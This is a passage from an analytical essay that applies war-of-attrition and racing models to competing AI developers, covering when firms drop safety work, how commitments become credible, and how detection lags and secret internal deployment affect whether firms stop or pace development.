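| 80% | 21 years | 5.2 years |
| 100% | 23 years | 5.8 years |

These are the latest dates at which an ordinary developer could still be holding out, and most contests end much sooner. When *h* is 0.1, one contest in a hundred never ends, because both developers are committed. The others last 4.8 years on average, slightly less than in the basic contest. A small chance of commitment therefore has little effect on how long developers typically hold out.

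A record of safety work is stronger evidence of commitment when the work is expensive. After four years, the chance that a surviving developer is committed rises from 10% to 50% if *h* is 0.4, but only to 15% if *h* is 0.1. Several years of cheap safety work are weak evidence, since an ordinary developer would probably have done the same.

The last ordinary developers on both sides must drop out at the same moment. Suppose all of A's ordinary types had dropped out by year 15 while some of B's remained. An ordinary B would then know that A was committed and would drop out at once. An ordinary A would foresee this and would not drop out in year 14, just before a large chance of winning, so A's ordinary types could not all have dropped out by year 15. Abreu and Gul use this argument to show that the equilibrium is unique. The argument determines both the timing and which side, if either, may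 give in at the start.

In their bargaining model, delay disappears as the chance of commitment approaches zero. But when two identical developers cannot moderate their demands, their contest approaches the drawn-out equilibrium of the basic game as *z* shrinks towards zero, in which the mean holding time is five years.

### Why an ordinary developer imitates a committed one

A developer that drops its safety work loses the prize and reveals that it was ordinary, not committed to never giving up. If it continues, its rival must still consider that it may be committed, and may drop its own safety work as a result. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) ran a laboratory version of Abreu and Gul's game and found that people do imitate committed types.

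An ordinary developer that imitates a committed one profits on average if it is thought more likely to be committed than its rival. If the two are equally likely to be committed, an ordinary developer expects to gain nothing, because it is indifferent between dropping on the first day and holding out. Suppose the developers have the same cost and prize, but A has a 20% chance of being committed and B has a 10% chance. Levin's equations then imply that B drops at the very start with probability 50%. For a prize of $10 billion, A's better reputation is worth $5 billion on average, even if A is ordinary.

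Gieczewski notes that if A had a tiny chance of being committed to never giving up and B had none, B would give in at once. A developer may therefore spend money on looking determined rather than on improving what it would win. Myatt also finds this incentive when players hide their prizes. If both developers spent enough to raise each other's estimates of their chances of commitment from 10% to 20%, neither would gain an advantage and both would have wasted the money.

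An imitator does real safety work until it stops, so the public benefits from the pretence. But rivals can respond only to what they see, so an ordinary developer has good reason to keep publishing test results and maintaining well-known research teams, and less reason to pay for precautions that nobody outside the company can observe.

### What would make a commitment believable

Maynard Smith's argument about announcements implies that a rival learns something from a promise never to drop safety work only if an ordinary developer would be unwilling to make that promise or unable to break it.

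Suppose safety work costs a developer $1 billion a year and the developer discounts at 10%. Dropping the work for good would save it $10 billion in present value. If it would lose at least that much by breaking a promise to continue, it would never drop the work, even if it expected its rival to hold out forever. At a discount rate of 20%, a loss of $5 billion would be enough, because the future savings count for less. A loss of a few hundred million dollars would deter a developer only if it was already close to indifferent between continuing and stopping.

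A public pledge costs little to make, and a developer that breaks it loses mainly goodwill. Some researchers might resign and some customers might leave. Unless those losses ran to billions of dollars, the pledge would do little to distinguish committed developers from ordinary ones. Writing it into contracts would strengthen it, for example by promising large customers a refund if the developer stopped testing. A committed developer could offer this at almost no cost because it would never expect to pay, whereas an ordinary one would have to budget for the refunds it would owe when it gave in.

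A charter can bind a company more tightly, depending on who can change it. If shareholders can amend it by an ordinary vote, the commitment lasts only as long as they want it to, and they would gain most from saving the running cost. The commitment is more believable if an amendment needs the consent of someone with no stake in the company's profits.

That person or group could be a board or trust with power over the company's directors, which could insist that safety work continue after the executives wanted to drop it. To convince a rival, its members would need to be independent of the share price and safe from dismissal by the managers they oversee. They would also need to see the company's internal testing, or they might not know when it had stopped. Their discretion would let them replace a test that no longer worked with a better one, which a rigid rule might prevent, but executives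 could also persuade them that the company had to cut its safeguards to keep up.

Safety can suffer when one developer's commitment to safety work is fully credible. If B is ordinary and becomes certain that A will never drop its safety work, B can no longer win the prize and will drop its own immediately. The public then has one permanently careful developer and one careless one, instead of two that each stay careful for a time. The result depends on the kind of contest. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's race, one firm's commitment to safety leads the others to slow down. In a contest over who stops racing first, the feared rival is one that will never stop racing.

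A developer could instead promise to keep its safeguards for as long as its rival does. It would never drop them first, so an ordinary rival would wait in vain for it to give in, just as it would against a committed developer. But if the rival then dropped its safety work, the promise would allow the developer to do the same.

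## Who gives up first when developers are unequal or numerous

Suppose developer A would gain $20 billion by outlasting developer B, while B would gain $10 billion by outlasting A. Each pays $1 billion a year for safety work, dropping it brings in nothing, neither discounts the future, and both know these figures. In the drawn-out equilibrium, A usually drops safety work first, even though it has more to win.

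### Why the developer with more to win usually loses

A's exit rate has to keep B indifferent between waiting and giving up, so it depends on B's cost and prize, not A's. B pays $1 billion a year for a chance at $10 billion, so A's exit rate is 0.1 a year. A's prize is twice as large, so B's exit rate is 0.05 a year. The rates add up to 0.15, so the contest lasts 6.7 years on average, and A gives up first two-thirds of the time.

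Equally strangely, a developer is more likely to win when its own running cost is higher. If A's cost doubled to $2 billion a year, B's exit rate would have to double, and A's chance of winning would rise from one-third to one-half. If a subsidy instead halved A's cost to $500 million, A's chance of winning would fall to one-fifth.

Levin finds the same pattern in an example with prizes of 5 and 10, calls it odd, and suggests that a more realistic equilibrium might have the player with the smaller prize leave immediately. Myatt reports that Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson had already found the drawn-out equilibrium troubling in 1989 and thought the weaker player should concede at once.

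They supported this view by adding a small chance that a player fights forever. In Levin's equations, let *z* again be the chance that each developer is committed. As before, both developers, if ordinary, must have given in by the same date. But A's exit rate is twice B's, so A would reach that point in half the time. The dates can match only if B drops out at the very start with some probability, which is 1 − √*z* in this example.

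| Chance that each developer is committed | Chance that B drops at the very start | Mean holding time, if the contest ends |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 1.8 years |
| 1% | 90% | 8 months |
| 0.01% | 99% | 24 days |

With *z* at 1%, A wins about 93% of the time, compared with 33% in the original game. Halving A's running cost also has opposite effects in the two versions. It lengthens the mean holding time from 6.7 years to eight in the original game, but shortens it from eight months to three when there is a 1% chance of commitment, because B becomes even more likely to give up at the start. Halving B's cost instead would make the two developers equally strong and raise the mean to ten years. A government that wanted both to keep up their safety work would therefore do far better to help the weaker one.

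### When one developer only looks weaker

Myatt asked whether the outcome of a contest with hidden prizes depends on the prizes themselves or on what rivals believe about them. In his model, unlike the symmetric one described earlier, the two players' beliefs can differ.

Suppose A's prize could be anything up to $20 billion and B's anything up to $16 billion, with every value equally likely. B looks weaker, but its prize is larger than A's 40% of the time. Myatt changed the game in three ways, each of which leaves a single equilibrium. A player may be unable to leave, it may fail to notice that its rival has left, or the contest may have a deadline after which chance decides the winner. As any of these changes becomes vanishingly small, the player that looks weaker almost always leaves at once, even if its prize is larger.

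The reason is that A can more believably threaten to hold out for a very long time. Only a developer with a very large prize would carry out such a threat, and only A's prize could exceed $16 billion. B responds by planning to give up sooner, which makes it safer for A to plan to hold out longer.

Myatt warns that exit is instant only if the alteration is extremely small. Suppose B's prize is $8 billion, half the maximum. A's prize is below $8 billion 40% of the time. The table applies his equations to the chance that a developer fails to notice its rival's exit and continues until its own planned date. The last column gives the average over all possible prizes.

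| Chance of missing a rival's exit | B's chance of winning with a prize of $8 billion | Mean holding time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31% | 2.6 years |
| 0.1% | 15% | 2.3 years |
| One in a million | 3% | 1.2 years |

Developers can cut testing quietly, so a 5% chance of missing a rival's exit seems more realistic than a one-in-a-million chance. At 5%, the contest lasts almost as long as one in which both developers have prizes of up to $16 billion and neither can miss the other's exit, which averages 2.7 years. Modest differences in perceived strength may therefore affect who wins more than how long the contest lasts.

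A deadline also has to be far off to have much effect. In another of Myatt's examples, the prizes have no upper limit. If they average $15 billion and $10 billion and holding out costs $1 billion a year, his deadline corresponds to 150 years. A player on the weaker side with a typical prize still wins 15% of the time, although its prize is the larger one 37% of the time. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero argue that when prizes have no upper limit, as they do here, neither a chance of committed players nor an added cost for the winner is enough to leave a single equilibrium, but their objection does not cover the deadline.

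The later version of Myatt's work, *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (2025), adds that uncertainty about a player tends to make that player stronger. Suppose rivals estimate one developer's prize at about $10 billion, with a standard deviation of $1 billion, and another's at about $9 billion, with a standard deviation of $3 billion. If both estimates follow a bell curve, the second developer has about a 2% chance of a prize above $15 billion, while the first has almost none. The second therefore looks stronger in Myatt's sense despite its lower average. A developer that keeps its finances private may gain an advantage over one that publishes them.

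### Why the weaker developer might stay anyway

If the weaker side usually left at once, long wars of attrition would be rare. Myatt explains delay by the possibility that players learn about each other while they fight. A developer that looks weaker today might continue for another year if a serious accident at its rival or a large hospital contract of its own could make it the stronger side. Delay would then depend on how often such news arrives and how much it could change the developers' relative strength, and the formula for the exit rate includes neither factor.

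Agastya and McAfee (2006) offer another explanation in *Continuing Wars of Attrition*. They treat a war as a series of battles, like a tug of war, in which each side chooses how much effort to exert and the side that exerts more effort moves the front one step. Losing the war is harmful, so a player gains by postponing defeat. Suppose defeat brings a loss of 10 and future payoffs lose 10% of their value each period. A player five battles from defeat that makes no effort faces a loss worth only 5.9 today, so it has no reason to concede immediately.

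Effort tends to rise as either side gets close to winning. The war can also settle into a draw in the middle, where neither side makes any effort or concedes. Two AI developers could reach a similar position if each kept a safety team that did very little, because neither expected more effort to be worthwhile. An analyst who recorded only whether the teams still existed would count this as a long holding time.

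### When market conditions rise and fall

Demand for careful AI suppliers could change from month to month. Suppose both developers can see how much cautious customers are spending, and each would drop its safety work if that spending fell below some threshold, even if it expected its rival to continue forever. The threshold is $800 million a year for A and $600 million for B. A's is higher because A has more to gain by dropping the work, such as a product it could release immediately.

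*Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2022) discusses Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon's result for this kind of contest. If the two players' exit values differ even slightly and conditions fluctuate, no equilibrium exists in which both players drop out at random at smoothly varying rates. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon concluded that one player simply leaves when conditions reach its threshold.

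A drawn-out contest requires both developers to be indifferent under the same conditions. When spending is between $600 million and $800 million, B certainly stays, so A would be waiting only for conditions to get worse and drops at $800 million. In a market that shrinks steadily, B could give A a reason to wait by having some chance of dropping when spending reaches $600 million, which happens only once. When spending fluctuates, it may cross $600 million many times within a few days, and the repeated chances would make B almost certain to drop, so its exit would no longer be left to chance.

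This result assumes that both developers know everything about each other's payoffs, that neither can resume safety work after stopping, and that each bases its decisions only on current conditions. Safety work can still last for years under these assumptions. If spending starts at $1 billion a year and falls by an average of $50 million a year, it takes four years on average to reach $800 million. Both developers continue until then because each prefers to, not because either is trying to outlast the other. A forecaster would need to know the thresholds and the trend in spending, but not the exit-rate formula.

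The order of exit remains uncertain. In work by Murto that Décamps and colleagues cite, the firm that seems able to last longer may still leave first. If the thresholds are close together, A may be willing to wait for B to drop out at $600 million, and B will drop out there if it expects A to stay.

In *The War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, Décamps and colleagues also conclude that unequal players can fight. They allow a player to have a small chance of leaving each time the market reaches one exact level, so the player can stay through many visits to that level. In their example with two firms, this is enough to restore the contest. In the case of the two developers, B might drop each time spending returns to $600 million, while A would hold out far below its own threshold and drop for certain only at some lower level, such as $500 million. The developer in the weaker position stays because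 the market may turn in its favour.

*Mixed Markov-Perfect Equilibria in the Continuous-Time War of Attrition* (2024), by the same three economists, proves that such games have an equilibrium when players may randomise in this broader way, and gives an example in which every equilibrium of this kind involves some randomising. Unequal players can therefore fight even when the market fluctuates, but a forecaster now has more equilibria to choose from, as the 2022 paper acknowledges.

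The 2022 paper makes one testable prediction. While both firms are holding out, their market values should move in opposite directions, because conditions that bring one closer to leaving help the other. If the firms were identical, their values would stay constant. The prediction would be hard to test on AI developers because safety work accounts for only a small part of their value.

### Does a large safety programme end first?

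Ghemawat and Nalebuff studied shrinking industries and reached a definite prediction by working backwards from the end of the market. If two firms have the same cost per unit of capacity and neither can close part of its plant, the larger one leaves first. It has more capacity to maintain, so it would become unprofitable sooner even as a monopolist.

In an example with two developers, one has a large safety programme that costs $1 billion a year, and the other has a small one that costs $600 million. Cautious customers currently pay a total of $2.4 billion a year extra for careful suppliers, and that amount falls by $200 million every year. The developers split this income equally while both continue their programmes, and neither discounts the future.

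- If it were alone, the large programme would cover its cost until year seven and the small one until year nine.
- Both developers therefore know that the large programme will end by year seven at the latest. Sharing the market, the small one loses money from year six, about $50 million in total by year seven, but it would then earn about $400 million on its own. It stays.
- The developer with the large programme knows that it cannot win. It drops in year two, when half the income no longer covers its cost.

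The large programme ends five years before it would have become unprofitable on its own. Neither developer takes losses to outlast the other, and no other outcome is consistent with both reasoning backwards in this way.

The argument depends on which developer could continue longer alone, which a large budget does not determine. Testing a model costs much the same whether a thousand or a million customers use it, so a company with more sales can spread the cost over more customers. Suppose the smaller developer could serve only half of the cautious customers, even with no competitor. Its programme would then stop covering its cost in year six, a year before the larger developer's. If it also had only a third of the income while both continued, it would drop out first, in year three.

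Two other conditions may not hold. Firms in the model have to close completely, but a developer can cut a large safety programme by a third without ending it. Working backwards also requires a date by which at least one developer would certainly have dropped its safety work, and there may be no such date if demand for careful suppliers is growing. Larger developers are therefore not generally more likely to drop their safety work first. An analyst would have to compare what each developer would earn as the only careful supplier with what its programme costs.

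### Five developers and room for two

More than two companies build frontier models, and the market might reward more than one of them for being careful. Klemperer and Bulow (1999), in *The Generalized War of Attrition*, study *N* + *K* firms competing for *N* prizes, so *K* firms must leave before the contest ends. If there are five developers and the market has room for two careful suppliers, *N* is 2 and *K* is 3.

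If leaving ends a firm's costs, the *K* − 1 firms with the smallest prizes leave at once. In the example, two developers leave immediately and three compete for the two places. Suppose three exits are still needed and a developer is about to leave first. Waiting another moment costs it money, but it cannot win in that moment because two others would also have to leave. It would rather leave slightly earlier, and so would every other developer in that position. Their planned exits move earlier until all but one of the required exits happen at the start. Once only three developers remain, any single exit makes the other two winners, so waiting is worthwhile.

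The instant exit doesn't require anyone to know in advance whose prizes are smallest. If developers still paid a tiny share of their costs after leaving, they would leave very quickly in order of their prizes, smallest first. The instant exit is the limit as that share shrinks to zero.

The result changes if a firm that leaves must keep paying its full cost until the contest is settled. In Klemperer and Bulow's example, companies choosing a technical standard all lose sales until the industry agrees on one, including those that have given up on their preferred design. A firm that expects to lose then saves nothing by leaving early. Each firm's planned exit date depends on its own prize and the number of prizes, but not on *K* or what the other firms do.

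Levin's lecture notes give a formula that also covers cases in between. Suppose safety work costs $1 billion a year and each developer's prize is equally likely to be anything up to $20 billion. The average times at which the five developers drop are:

| Event | Costs end on dropping | Half the cost continues | Full cost continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer drops | At once | 4 months | 1.3 years |
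| Second drops | At once | 2.0 years | 4.7 years |
| Third drops, ending the contest | 6.7 years | 8.7 years | 11.3 years |

In the last column, a developer with a prize of $10 billion plans to hold out for 7.7 years whether it has three rivals or 30. In the first column, the surplus developers lengthen the contest even though they leave immediately. If only three developers had started out competing for the two places, the contest would have lasted 3.3 years on average. When five start, the three that remain are those with the largest prizes, so they hold out for twice as long.

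Myatt objects that these results assume every firm looks alike to its rivals. If some looked even slightly weaker, he would expect all *K* weaker-looking firms to leave at once. Three of the five developers would then leave on the first day, and the other two would win immediately. Klemperer and Bulow acknowledge that this outcome seems natural when firms differ.

When every developer knows the others' prizes, there are many more equilibria. Levin describes one in which all five players hold out at first, and the first to leave determines which two win. The other two then leave immediately. For AI developers, this would mean that all five companies do safety work for several years and then three of them stop on the same day. A long period with no exits would not rule this out.

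The volunteer's problem fits the same framework. Suppose five developers each lose $1 billion a year for lack of a shared testing method, and one of them has to build it. The other four get it free, so there are four prizes and one surplus player, and nobody has to give in at the start. Levin compares this to penguins waiting for one of them to jump into the water and find out whether there are sharks. Suppose also that each developer's saving from getting the method free is equally likely to be any amount up to $20 billion. A developer that would save $10 billion plans to wait 15 years before building it, compared with 3.9 years if there were only two developers. But any of the five may give in first, so the average wait for the method falls from 3.3 years with two developers to 2.7 with five.

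### Which costs continue after a developer drops

A developer that gives up its safety work stops paying for testing, safeguards and delay almost immediately. Some costs last longer, such as contracts with outside testers or the wages of staff finishing a project, but they probably amount to much less than half the running cost. In this respect, safety work resembles the case in the first column of the table. If many developers compete for a few places as trusted suppliers, those with the least to gain should drop out early and leave a small group that holds out for much longer.

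Safety work differs from a choice of technical standard, even though the shared risk of disaster also remains after a developer drops its safeguards. When firms are choosing a standard, Klemperer and Bulow's second case, the continuing cost ends once enough firms have given in, so every firm wants the contest to finish. The risk from AI continues after the last surplus developer drops its safeguards, and it may be greater by then.

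The second case would fit better if all the developers were losing business because customers could not tell which suppliers would remain careful. A hospital might postpone buying any AI system until that was clear. Every developer, including those that had already dropped their safety work, would then lose sales until the only suppliers still doing safety work were those that would keep it up. The more sales each developer lost this way, the more gradual the exits would be. Buyers could reduce the loss by choosing suppliers earlier, but the surplus developers would then have less reason to keep up their safety work in the meantime.

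## When holding out means racing on under shared risk of disaster

Most of the contests so far were about who drops safety work first. When the contest is about who stops development first, holding out means building more capable systems, so a longer contest exposes everyone to more danger.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and ask why firms that would both like to stop find it hard to do so.

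### A danger that lasts until both firms stop

In their model, two identical firms develop a technology at the same fixed speed. Either can stop at any time but cannot start again, because rebuilding its teams and equipment would cost too much. A firm that stops keeps selling what it has built, but its profit shrinks while its rival continues. The disaster rate, *λ*, depends only on the more advanced firm's technology, called the frontier, and never falls as it advances. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. The risk disappears only once both have stopped, so a firm that stops alone is still in danger.

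Suppose development raises a firm's profit at a rate of 50% a year while its rival's technology stands still. Continuing for one more day raises all of the firm's future profit by a small fraction, but also exposes all of it to another day's risk of disaster. The firm gains by continuing while the disaster rate is below 50% a year, and by stopping once it is higher. The firm's discount rate doesn't matter, because the gain and the risk apply to the same future profit.

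The discount rate does matter if the danger stays at its last level after both firms stop, as it might if systems already in use were dangerous. Stopping then only keeps the danger from growing, which a patient firm values more. Suppose development raises profit by 20% a year and the disaster rate grows by 40% a year. If stopping ended the danger, a firm whose rival had stopped would stop when the disaster rate reached 20%, however patient it was. If the danger persists, the formula in Fudenberg and Koh's appendix implies that the firm stops at a disaster rate of 10% if it discounts at 10% a year, but only at 30% if it discounts at 30%.

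### How far the race goes when each firm sees the other stop

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm notices at once when the other stops, and stopping ends the danger, the frontier always ends up between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is where a monopolist would stop. The ceiling is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it assumed the rival would advance no further. That assumption makes the firm too optimistic about its competitive position, so if even that firm would stop, the danger must be serious.

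No firm goes past the ceiling, because once one firm stops there, the other does best to stop too. Each firm therefore knows that it can end the danger immediately by stopping, and it would earn less by continuing. The floor holds because the last firm still developing has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would. In the model, a rival's technology never reduces the percentage by which development raises a firm's profit.

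In one of the paper's examples, two firms share a market. If one unit of time is a year, a firm's own progress raises the value of its market by 30% a year. When the firms are level, progress also adds 50% a year by taking customers from the rival. The disaster rate starts at 20% a year and grows by 40% a year. The floor is at 1.9 years of development and the ceiling is at 3.5 years, when the disaster rate reaches 80%. In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh calculate, the firms stop together at the ceiling. If market share depended much more strongly on technology, one firm would stop earlier and the other would follow before the ceiling.

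Seeing each other clearly limits the race between these two firms, but the ceiling is far from a safe level. By the time they stop, the chance that a disaster has already happened is 78%. If they could sign a binding agreement, they would stop after one year, when the chance is 22%, because customers taken from each other add nothing to their joint profit.

### Why a delay in noticing creates a war of attrition

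A firm may not learn immediately that its rival has stopped. Let *ω*, the detection rate, be the chance per year that a firm learns of a stop that has already happened. The average lag is 1/*ω* years, so a detection rate of 12 means a lag of one month on average.

During the lag, the technology of the firm that stopped first stands still while its rival's advances, and the firm still faces the risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh analyze this in a simple case where a firm's own development raises its profit at a constant rate *α*, its rival's development lowers that profit at a rate *β*, and the disaster rate is constant and greater than *α*. In this case, both firms would stop on the first day if each could see the other stop.

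The table applies their formulas to two firms that each earn $1 billion a year. A firm's own development raises its profit at 50% a year, and its rival's development lowers it at 25% a year. The disaster rate is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year, and the discount rate is 30%.

| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both race forever | $0.95 billion |
| The firm stops and its rival never notices | $0.65 billion |
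| The firm stops first, with an average lag of a year | $1.70 billion |
| The firm stops second, with an average lag of a year | $2.41 billion |
| Both stop at once | $3.33 billion |

Both firms do best by stopping together. But if one has to stop first, each would rather it were the other, because the second to stop gains $710 million by waiting. Each firm also loses by continuing to race while it waits. These are the two main conditions for a war of attrition, although here the loss is a fall in the value of two businesses under threat, and neither firm is paying for safeguards.

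A short detection lag keeps the contest short. With an average lag of a month, stopping second is worth only about $180 million more than stopping first, while racing on together destroys about $2.5 billion of value a year, so waiting can break even only if the rival is likely to stop within about three weeks. More generally, Fudenberg and Koh show that if detection is fast enough, and the danger and the harm from competition stay within certain limits, the frontier passes the ceiling on average by an amount similar to the detection lag.

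### The detection rate below which endless racing sustains itself

If detection is slow enough, a firm gains nothing by stopping first, and both can race until a disaster happens. For each dollar of current yearly profit, racing forever is worth 1/(*r* + *λ* − *α* + *β*). Stopping first is worth (1 + *ω*/*r*)/(*ω* + *r* + *λ* + *β*), if the rival stops as soon as it notices. The two are equal when the detection rate is

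*ω* = *rα*/(*λ* − *α* + *β*).

Here *r* is the discount rate, *λ* is the disaster rate, *α* is the rate at which a firm's own development raises its profit, and *β* is the rate at which its rival's development lowers it. Below this detection rate, endless racing is an equilibrium, but the firms could also stop together at once, so slow detection does not make ruin certain. Above it, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, although a disaster may come first.

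Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the formula with *r* = 0.1, *λ* = 1, *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.25, which gives a threshold of 1/15, or an average lag of 15 years. These values don't meet a condition they state for the example, that *r* must exceed *α* − *β* (here 0.25). The condition ensures that a race between two level firms would have a finite value even without a disaster. Raising *r* to 0.3, as in the table above, satisfies it and gives a threshold of 0.2, or an average lag of five years.

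Impatience makes endless racing easier to sustain, because a firm that stops first is rewarded only after its rival notices. In the example, the tolerable lag falls from five years to two and a half at a discount rate of 60%. A higher disaster rate lengthens the tolerable lag by making racing less attractive. A higher *β* also lengthens it, because a firm that stops suffers from its rival's progress only until the rival notices, rather than forever.

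A large AI company could hardly hide for five years that it had stopped training new AI models, because its rivals would notice that it was buying fewer chips and releasing nothing new. But rivals in the theoretical model get conclusive proof that a firm has stopped, which few real signs provide. A company that releases nothing may be training a much larger AI model in secret. The relevant lag is therefore the time it takes to prove that a firm has stopped, which could be much longer than rumours take to spread.

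### When a rival might never stop

So far, each firm has known that its rival would stop under the right conditions. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be a type that never stops, which is the counterpart of a developer committed to safety work. The outcome then depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is willing to stop at all.

Consider the same two firms with an average detection lag of two years. If one of them stops and its rival never does, its business is worth $307 million less than if it had raced on. It can take that risk in two ways:

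- It can stop first and hope for an answer. A willing rival then stops when it notices, and the firm is $348 million better off than under endless racing. The gamble pays if the chance that the rival is willing exceeds 47%.
- It can stop on the same day as its rival, if both expect this. The temptation is to race on until it has proof that the rival really stopped. Waiting for proof costs $1.28 billion if the rival has stopped, because of the danger during the lag, and saves $307 million if the rival never stops. Stopping on the day pays if the chance that the rival is willing exceeds 19%.

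These two limits create three zones of trust.

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Equilibria between two willing firms |
|---|---|
| Below 19% | Both race forever |
| 19% to 47% | Both may stop at once, or both may race forever |
| Above 47% | Both may stop at once; certain endless racing is no longer possible |

In the high-trust zone there may still be equilibria in which two willing firms sometimes race forever, but the chance of that falls quickly as trust rises. The chance is at most 5% if each firm thinks the other is 80% likely to be willing.

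Faster detection moves the two limits in opposite directions. It makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival answers sooner. But it also makes waiting for proof cheaper, so each firm needs more trust before it will stop on an agreed day without seeing its rival do the same. Suppose each firm thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is willing:

- With an average lag of more than about 22 months, waiting for proof is so dangerous that the two can stop together.
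- With a lag between six and 22 months, each would rather wait for proof. Neither wants to stop first either, so every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- With a lag of less than six months, stopping first begins to pay. At one month, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 35%.

In this example, an inspection scheme that cut the lag from two years to one would therefore do harm, while one that cut it to a month would help.

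The trust required is low here because the disaster rate is so high. In a milder case, suppose a firm's own development raises its profit at 10% a year, its rival's development lowers it at 5%, the disaster rate is 12% and the discount rate is 10%. With a detection lag of a year, the firms race forever in every equilibrium unless each thinks there is at least a 44% chance that the other is willing to stop, compared with 25% for the same lag in the original example. When the danger only slightly outweighs the gain from development, firms gain less by stopping, so they need more confidence in each other.

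### When firms can slow down and speed up again

AI developers usually discuss temporary restraint, such as Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, rather than stopping for good. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let each firm choose any speed from zero to full at every moment, so it can pause and resume.

Safety knowledge also advances, at a fixed speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' full speed. Disaster can happen only while the frontier is ahead of safety, so a pause does not remove the danger until safety has caught up. Pacing means letting the frontier advance only as fast as safety does.

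Suppose the disaster rate doesn't depend on how far the frontier is ahead of safety. If two level firms race, each firm's profit grows at *α* − *β*. If they pace, it grows at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but without danger. Pacing is therefore worth at least as much to each firm as racing when the disaster rate is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the profit growth that pacing gives up.

If a firm's rival always races, the firm loses (1 − *g*)*α* of its own growth by slowing down and doesn't slow the rival. If the firm is in the lead, it gains a period of safety until the rival catches up. Slowing down is worthwhile for such a leader only if the disaster rate is above (1 − *g*)*α*.

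With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. These would be extreme as yearly rates, so the results below use ten years as the unit of time. A firm's own development then raises its profit at 20% a year, its rival's development lowers it at 10% a year, and the cutoffs are disaster rates of 5% and 10% a year. The discount rate is 30% a year.

- Below 5% a year, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
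- From 5% to 10%, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 10%, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

These results cover equilibria in which firms respond only to where safety and their rivals currently stand. Fudenberg and Koh show that threats based on past behaviour can also sustain pacing when its payoff is at least as high as racing's. At a disaster rate of 7.5%, pacing is worth 10% more to each firm than racing, but neither firm can get that gain by slowing down alone if its rival always races.

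Under pacing in the model, a firm that is behind races at full speed until it catches up, while the leader stays at the safety level. A lead equal to one year's full-speed work would disappear in two years. A company that slows down first therefore has to accept that its rival will catch up.

Firms also have to slow down before the frontier gets too far ahead of safety. After that, pausing means a long, dangerous wait for a safe period that may never come. At a disaster rate of 7.5% a year, two evenly matched firms will pause only if safety can catch up within about ten months. If it would take longer, they race forever, even in the equilibrium built around pacing.

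### When patience favours slowing down

Under constant risk, neither cutoff depends on the discount rate, for the same reason that the floor and ceiling don't. At every moment, racing above the safety level brings the same extra growth and the same chance of losing everything, so a firm faces the same comparison however much it cares about the distant future.

Patience still affects how long the firms will wait for safety to catch up. The two firms in the last example would pause for up to two years, rather than ten months, if their discount rate were 15% a year instead of 30%.

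If the danger grows with the frontier's lead over safety, patience also affects which of the three regions the outcome falls in. A race then starts out fairly safe and becomes more dangerous each year, and a patient firm gives more weight to the later years. Fudenberg and Koh convert the growing danger into an effective rate, which is the constant disaster rate that would make racing worth the same, and compare it with the cutoffs.

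In one of their illustrations, the disaster rate rises by 3.2 percentage points for each year of racing. For a firm that discounts at 30% a year, the effective rate is 9%, and racing and pacing are both equilibria. For a firm that faces the same danger but discounts at 15%, the effective rate is 12.6%, which is above the upper cutoff, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. Greater patience therefore rules out constant racing in this example, whereas in a contest over safety work it often prolongs the holdout.

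Faster progress in safety lowers both cutoffs. Under constant risk, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 cuts them to 2.5% and 5% a year. But if the danger starts at zero and grows with the lead, a racing equilibrium can still exist even when safety advances almost as fast as full-speed development, because the frontier then pulls away from safety so slowly that racing stays fairly safe for a long time.

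### Models that rivals cannot see

AI companies often use a new model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. In their model, a capability earns nothing, poses no danger and is invisible to the rival until it is deployed.

A firm that has agreed to pace can therefore speed up in secret. With a lag of one year and *g* at 0.5, it gains half a year's worth of full-speed development before its rival notices. The rival may then race too, but if both firms have the same top speed, it never closes the gap. A longer lag means a larger lead and so a greater temptation to cheat.

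With the same figures and constant risk, the longest lag at which pacing can survive is:

| Disaster rate per year | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 10.5 months |
| 7.5% | 32 months |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

Secrecy matters most when the danger only just justifies restraint. A six-month lag would end pacing if the danger were 5.5%, but not if it were 6%. Above 10%, a firm would rather pace than build a secret lead, even if its rival never punished it for building one.

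Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within companies, such as staff from METR, which tests AI models, could shorten the lag by reporting on internal progress. Earlier news never harms pacing in this model, but in *Racing to Ruin* it could prevent firms from stopping together. The models differ in what a rival may fail to notice and in whether a rival might be unwilling to stop at all.

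| | *Racing to Ruin* | *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Stop for good | Slow or pause, then resume if desired |
| Source of danger | Continuing to develop | A frontier ahead of safety |
| Effect of a joint stop | Danger ends at once | Danger lasts until safety catches up |
| What a rival may notice late | A stop | A secret speed-up |
| Doubt about the rival's willingness | Included in one version | None |

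Going first is riskier when restraint is permanent, because a firm that stops for good cannot respond if its rival races on. A firm that only slows down can speed up again once it sees what the rival does. Temporary restraint is closer to what AI companies have tried, but neither model covers a firm that can resume development and also suspects that its rival will never slow down. These companies may be in that situation.

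### More than two firms

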